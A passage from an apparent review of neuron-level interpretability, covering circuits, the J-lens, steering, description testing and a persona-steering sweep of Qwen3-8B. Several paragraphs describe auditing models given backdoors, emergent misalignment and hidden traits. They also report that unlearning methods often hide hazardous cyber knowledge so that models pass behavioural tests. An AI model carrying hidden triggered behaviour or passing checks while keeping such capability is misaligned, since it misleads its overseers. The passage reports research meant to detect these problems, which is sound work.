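They also measured completeness, which uses the same formula as faithfulness but sets the circuit's units to their average values and leaves everything else intact. A completeness of 0 means that the behaviour disappears without the circuit. Faithfulness therefore tests whether the chosen units are sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether they are necessary.

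Circuits of neuron activities were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. When the team ranked units with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. Relevance propagation, the modified backward pass that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also studied, removed this difference and needed only one backward pass instead of ten. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores on both measures.

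A gated neuron's activity is the product of two quantities. Relevance propagation multiplies each quantity by its gradient, which credits each with the full effect and doubles the total. The researchers therefore halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such quantities.

The count covers only the MLPs' share of the task, because the attention layers ran normally, and a neuron that mattered at two tokens counted twice. But the comparison weakens one argument for SAEs, at least for a narrow grammatical choice. It may also help explain why the "neuron skyline" did so badly at removing gender bias in the experiments by Marks and colleagues. Repeating those experiments with neuron activities would test that explanation.

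Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activity by some factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

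The team also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions of this kind. They could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions by varying the neuron's activity between zero and twice its normal level. The neuron's automatic description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. This description gets the subject right but omits that the neuron helps produce the capital's name.

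### Reading the output with the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to look through the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description, and the words its output vector promotes. They find those words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026.

Instead of skipping the remaining layers, as the logit lens does, the J-lens replaces them with a linear approximation. In outline, it reads a vector $w$ at layer $l$ as

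$$\ell_J(w)=W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\bar J_l\,w, \qquad \bar J_l=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l} .$$

The Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final}}/\partial h_l$ is a matrix that gives the rate at which each coordinate of the final activation changes with each coordinate at layer $l$. Averaging it over many token positions produces one matrix per layer, which researchers can apply to any neuron in that layer.

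This could reveal effects that the logit lens misses. For example, it might associate Gemma's "primary" feature with "school", the word the model repeated when steered with that feature.

The average can be noisy because some positions contribute unreliable gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce the noise by grouping similar activations, fitting a Jacobian to each group, and learning how to weight each one. In practice, the weighting mostly removes groups that give poor readings. Their J++ lens identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens.

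But it still uses a single matrix per layer, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on context. If a neuron raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is 0, and the neuron appears to have no effect on that word.

Behaviours with no characteristic word are also a problem. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) used the J-lens in reverse to calculate a steering direction from a few words. In this personal experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the method worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capital letters, but it was brittle for complex behaviours that a few words could not represent. Someone searching for neurons that cause deception would probably have similar trouble if they relied on the words those neurons promote.

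### Steering and detection with neurons

Shone and Dunlap steered open-weight models with the output vectors of selected neurons, and this worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The AI agents that Tan and colleagues tested had the opposite difficulty with SAE features, perhaps partly because they had no access to the words a feature promotes. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different tests and standards of comparison.

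Neurons have a clearer advantage for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart at the same position in the original, whereas an SAE trained on one model may fit the other less well. Shone and Dunlap compared these pairs in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. The behaviours included backdoors (which appear only after a trigger), emergent misalignment, and traits acquired from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

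Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with the GPT-4o results on emergent misalignment, where the toxic persona feature could already produce misaligned answers in the original model. They also used the comparison to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the model's weights. These methods could reduce the need for questions that provoke the misbehaviour, which the search in GPT-4o relied on, but they still require the original model.

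They applied the same comparison to public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A correction can therefore pass a behavioural test even though the model can still produce the output that the correction was meant to prevent.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Choosing neurons by their descriptions works only if the descriptions are accurate. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. The researchers traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped each neuron's strong activations by function. Most neurons had only one function or one far more important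 than the rest.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the real activity with the simulated one, where the neuron was strongly active, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
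- A model used the description to write new text. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because it uses random text. The misleading label "references to coffee" would probably pass, since few random passages contain the word "coffin". The simulation is better evidence, because an inaccurate description should fail to restore the model's predictions. But it covers only strong activations, and it shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, not what steering with that neuron will do.

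Descriptions may also fail on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) proposes testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. Such tests would be especially useful for correcting misbehaviour, which often occurs on prompts unlike ordinary text.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model could do without most of its neurons on any one token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activities in the selected experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this test left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

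inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The second figure matters more to someone choosing neurons, because it is closer to the number of candidates. It doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' result, since predicting all kinds of text requires many more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". Attribution for a particular behaviour can therefore shorten the list greatly, whereas activity alone leaves a very long one.

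### What changing the unit does not solve

Steering a neuron can have off-target effects even when the neuron has a single clear function. Turning down the "John" neuron to stop a model from naming John the Ripper might also make it worse at naming the author of the Gospel. An SAE might have separate features for the two contexts, and steering only the relevant one would be more precise. Such feature splitting makes it harder to remove a whole concept but can help when correcting one use of it.

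Redundancy is a problem with neurons as well as features. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Ablating one neuron at a time can therefore miss real causes, and there are far too many possible groups of neurons to test them all.

Neurons also don't include attention's contribution, since the sum at the start of this section describes $M_t$ and attention adds a separate term, $A_t$. An SAE trained on the residual stream can learn features from both terms. If an attention head copies a user's false claim into the answer, there may be no neuron whose removal would prevent it.

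The problems of steering strength also remain. When researchers add a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, later layers can respond in complicated ways, as they did to Hewitt's trained vectors. Hewitt advises relying on thorough evaluation of an intervention's effects, whatever theory the intervention is based on.

Choosing neurons instead of learned features does make it feasible to run a crude test on every candidate. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons in both directions and asked the model "Who are you?" This took about 1.9 million short replies, including retries at lower strengths. In 3.9% of the 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron was turned up.

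The search used only one prompt, and no person checked Claude Haiku 5.5's labels for the replies. The first push for each neuron was 1.25 times as long as a typical activation, far larger than most neurons would produce on their own. Danilov and colleagues found that pushing hard enough even in random directions often has consistent effects. The neurons the search found can change the model's identity, but finding out which of them normally maintain it would require ablating them at their activity levels in ordinary conversations.
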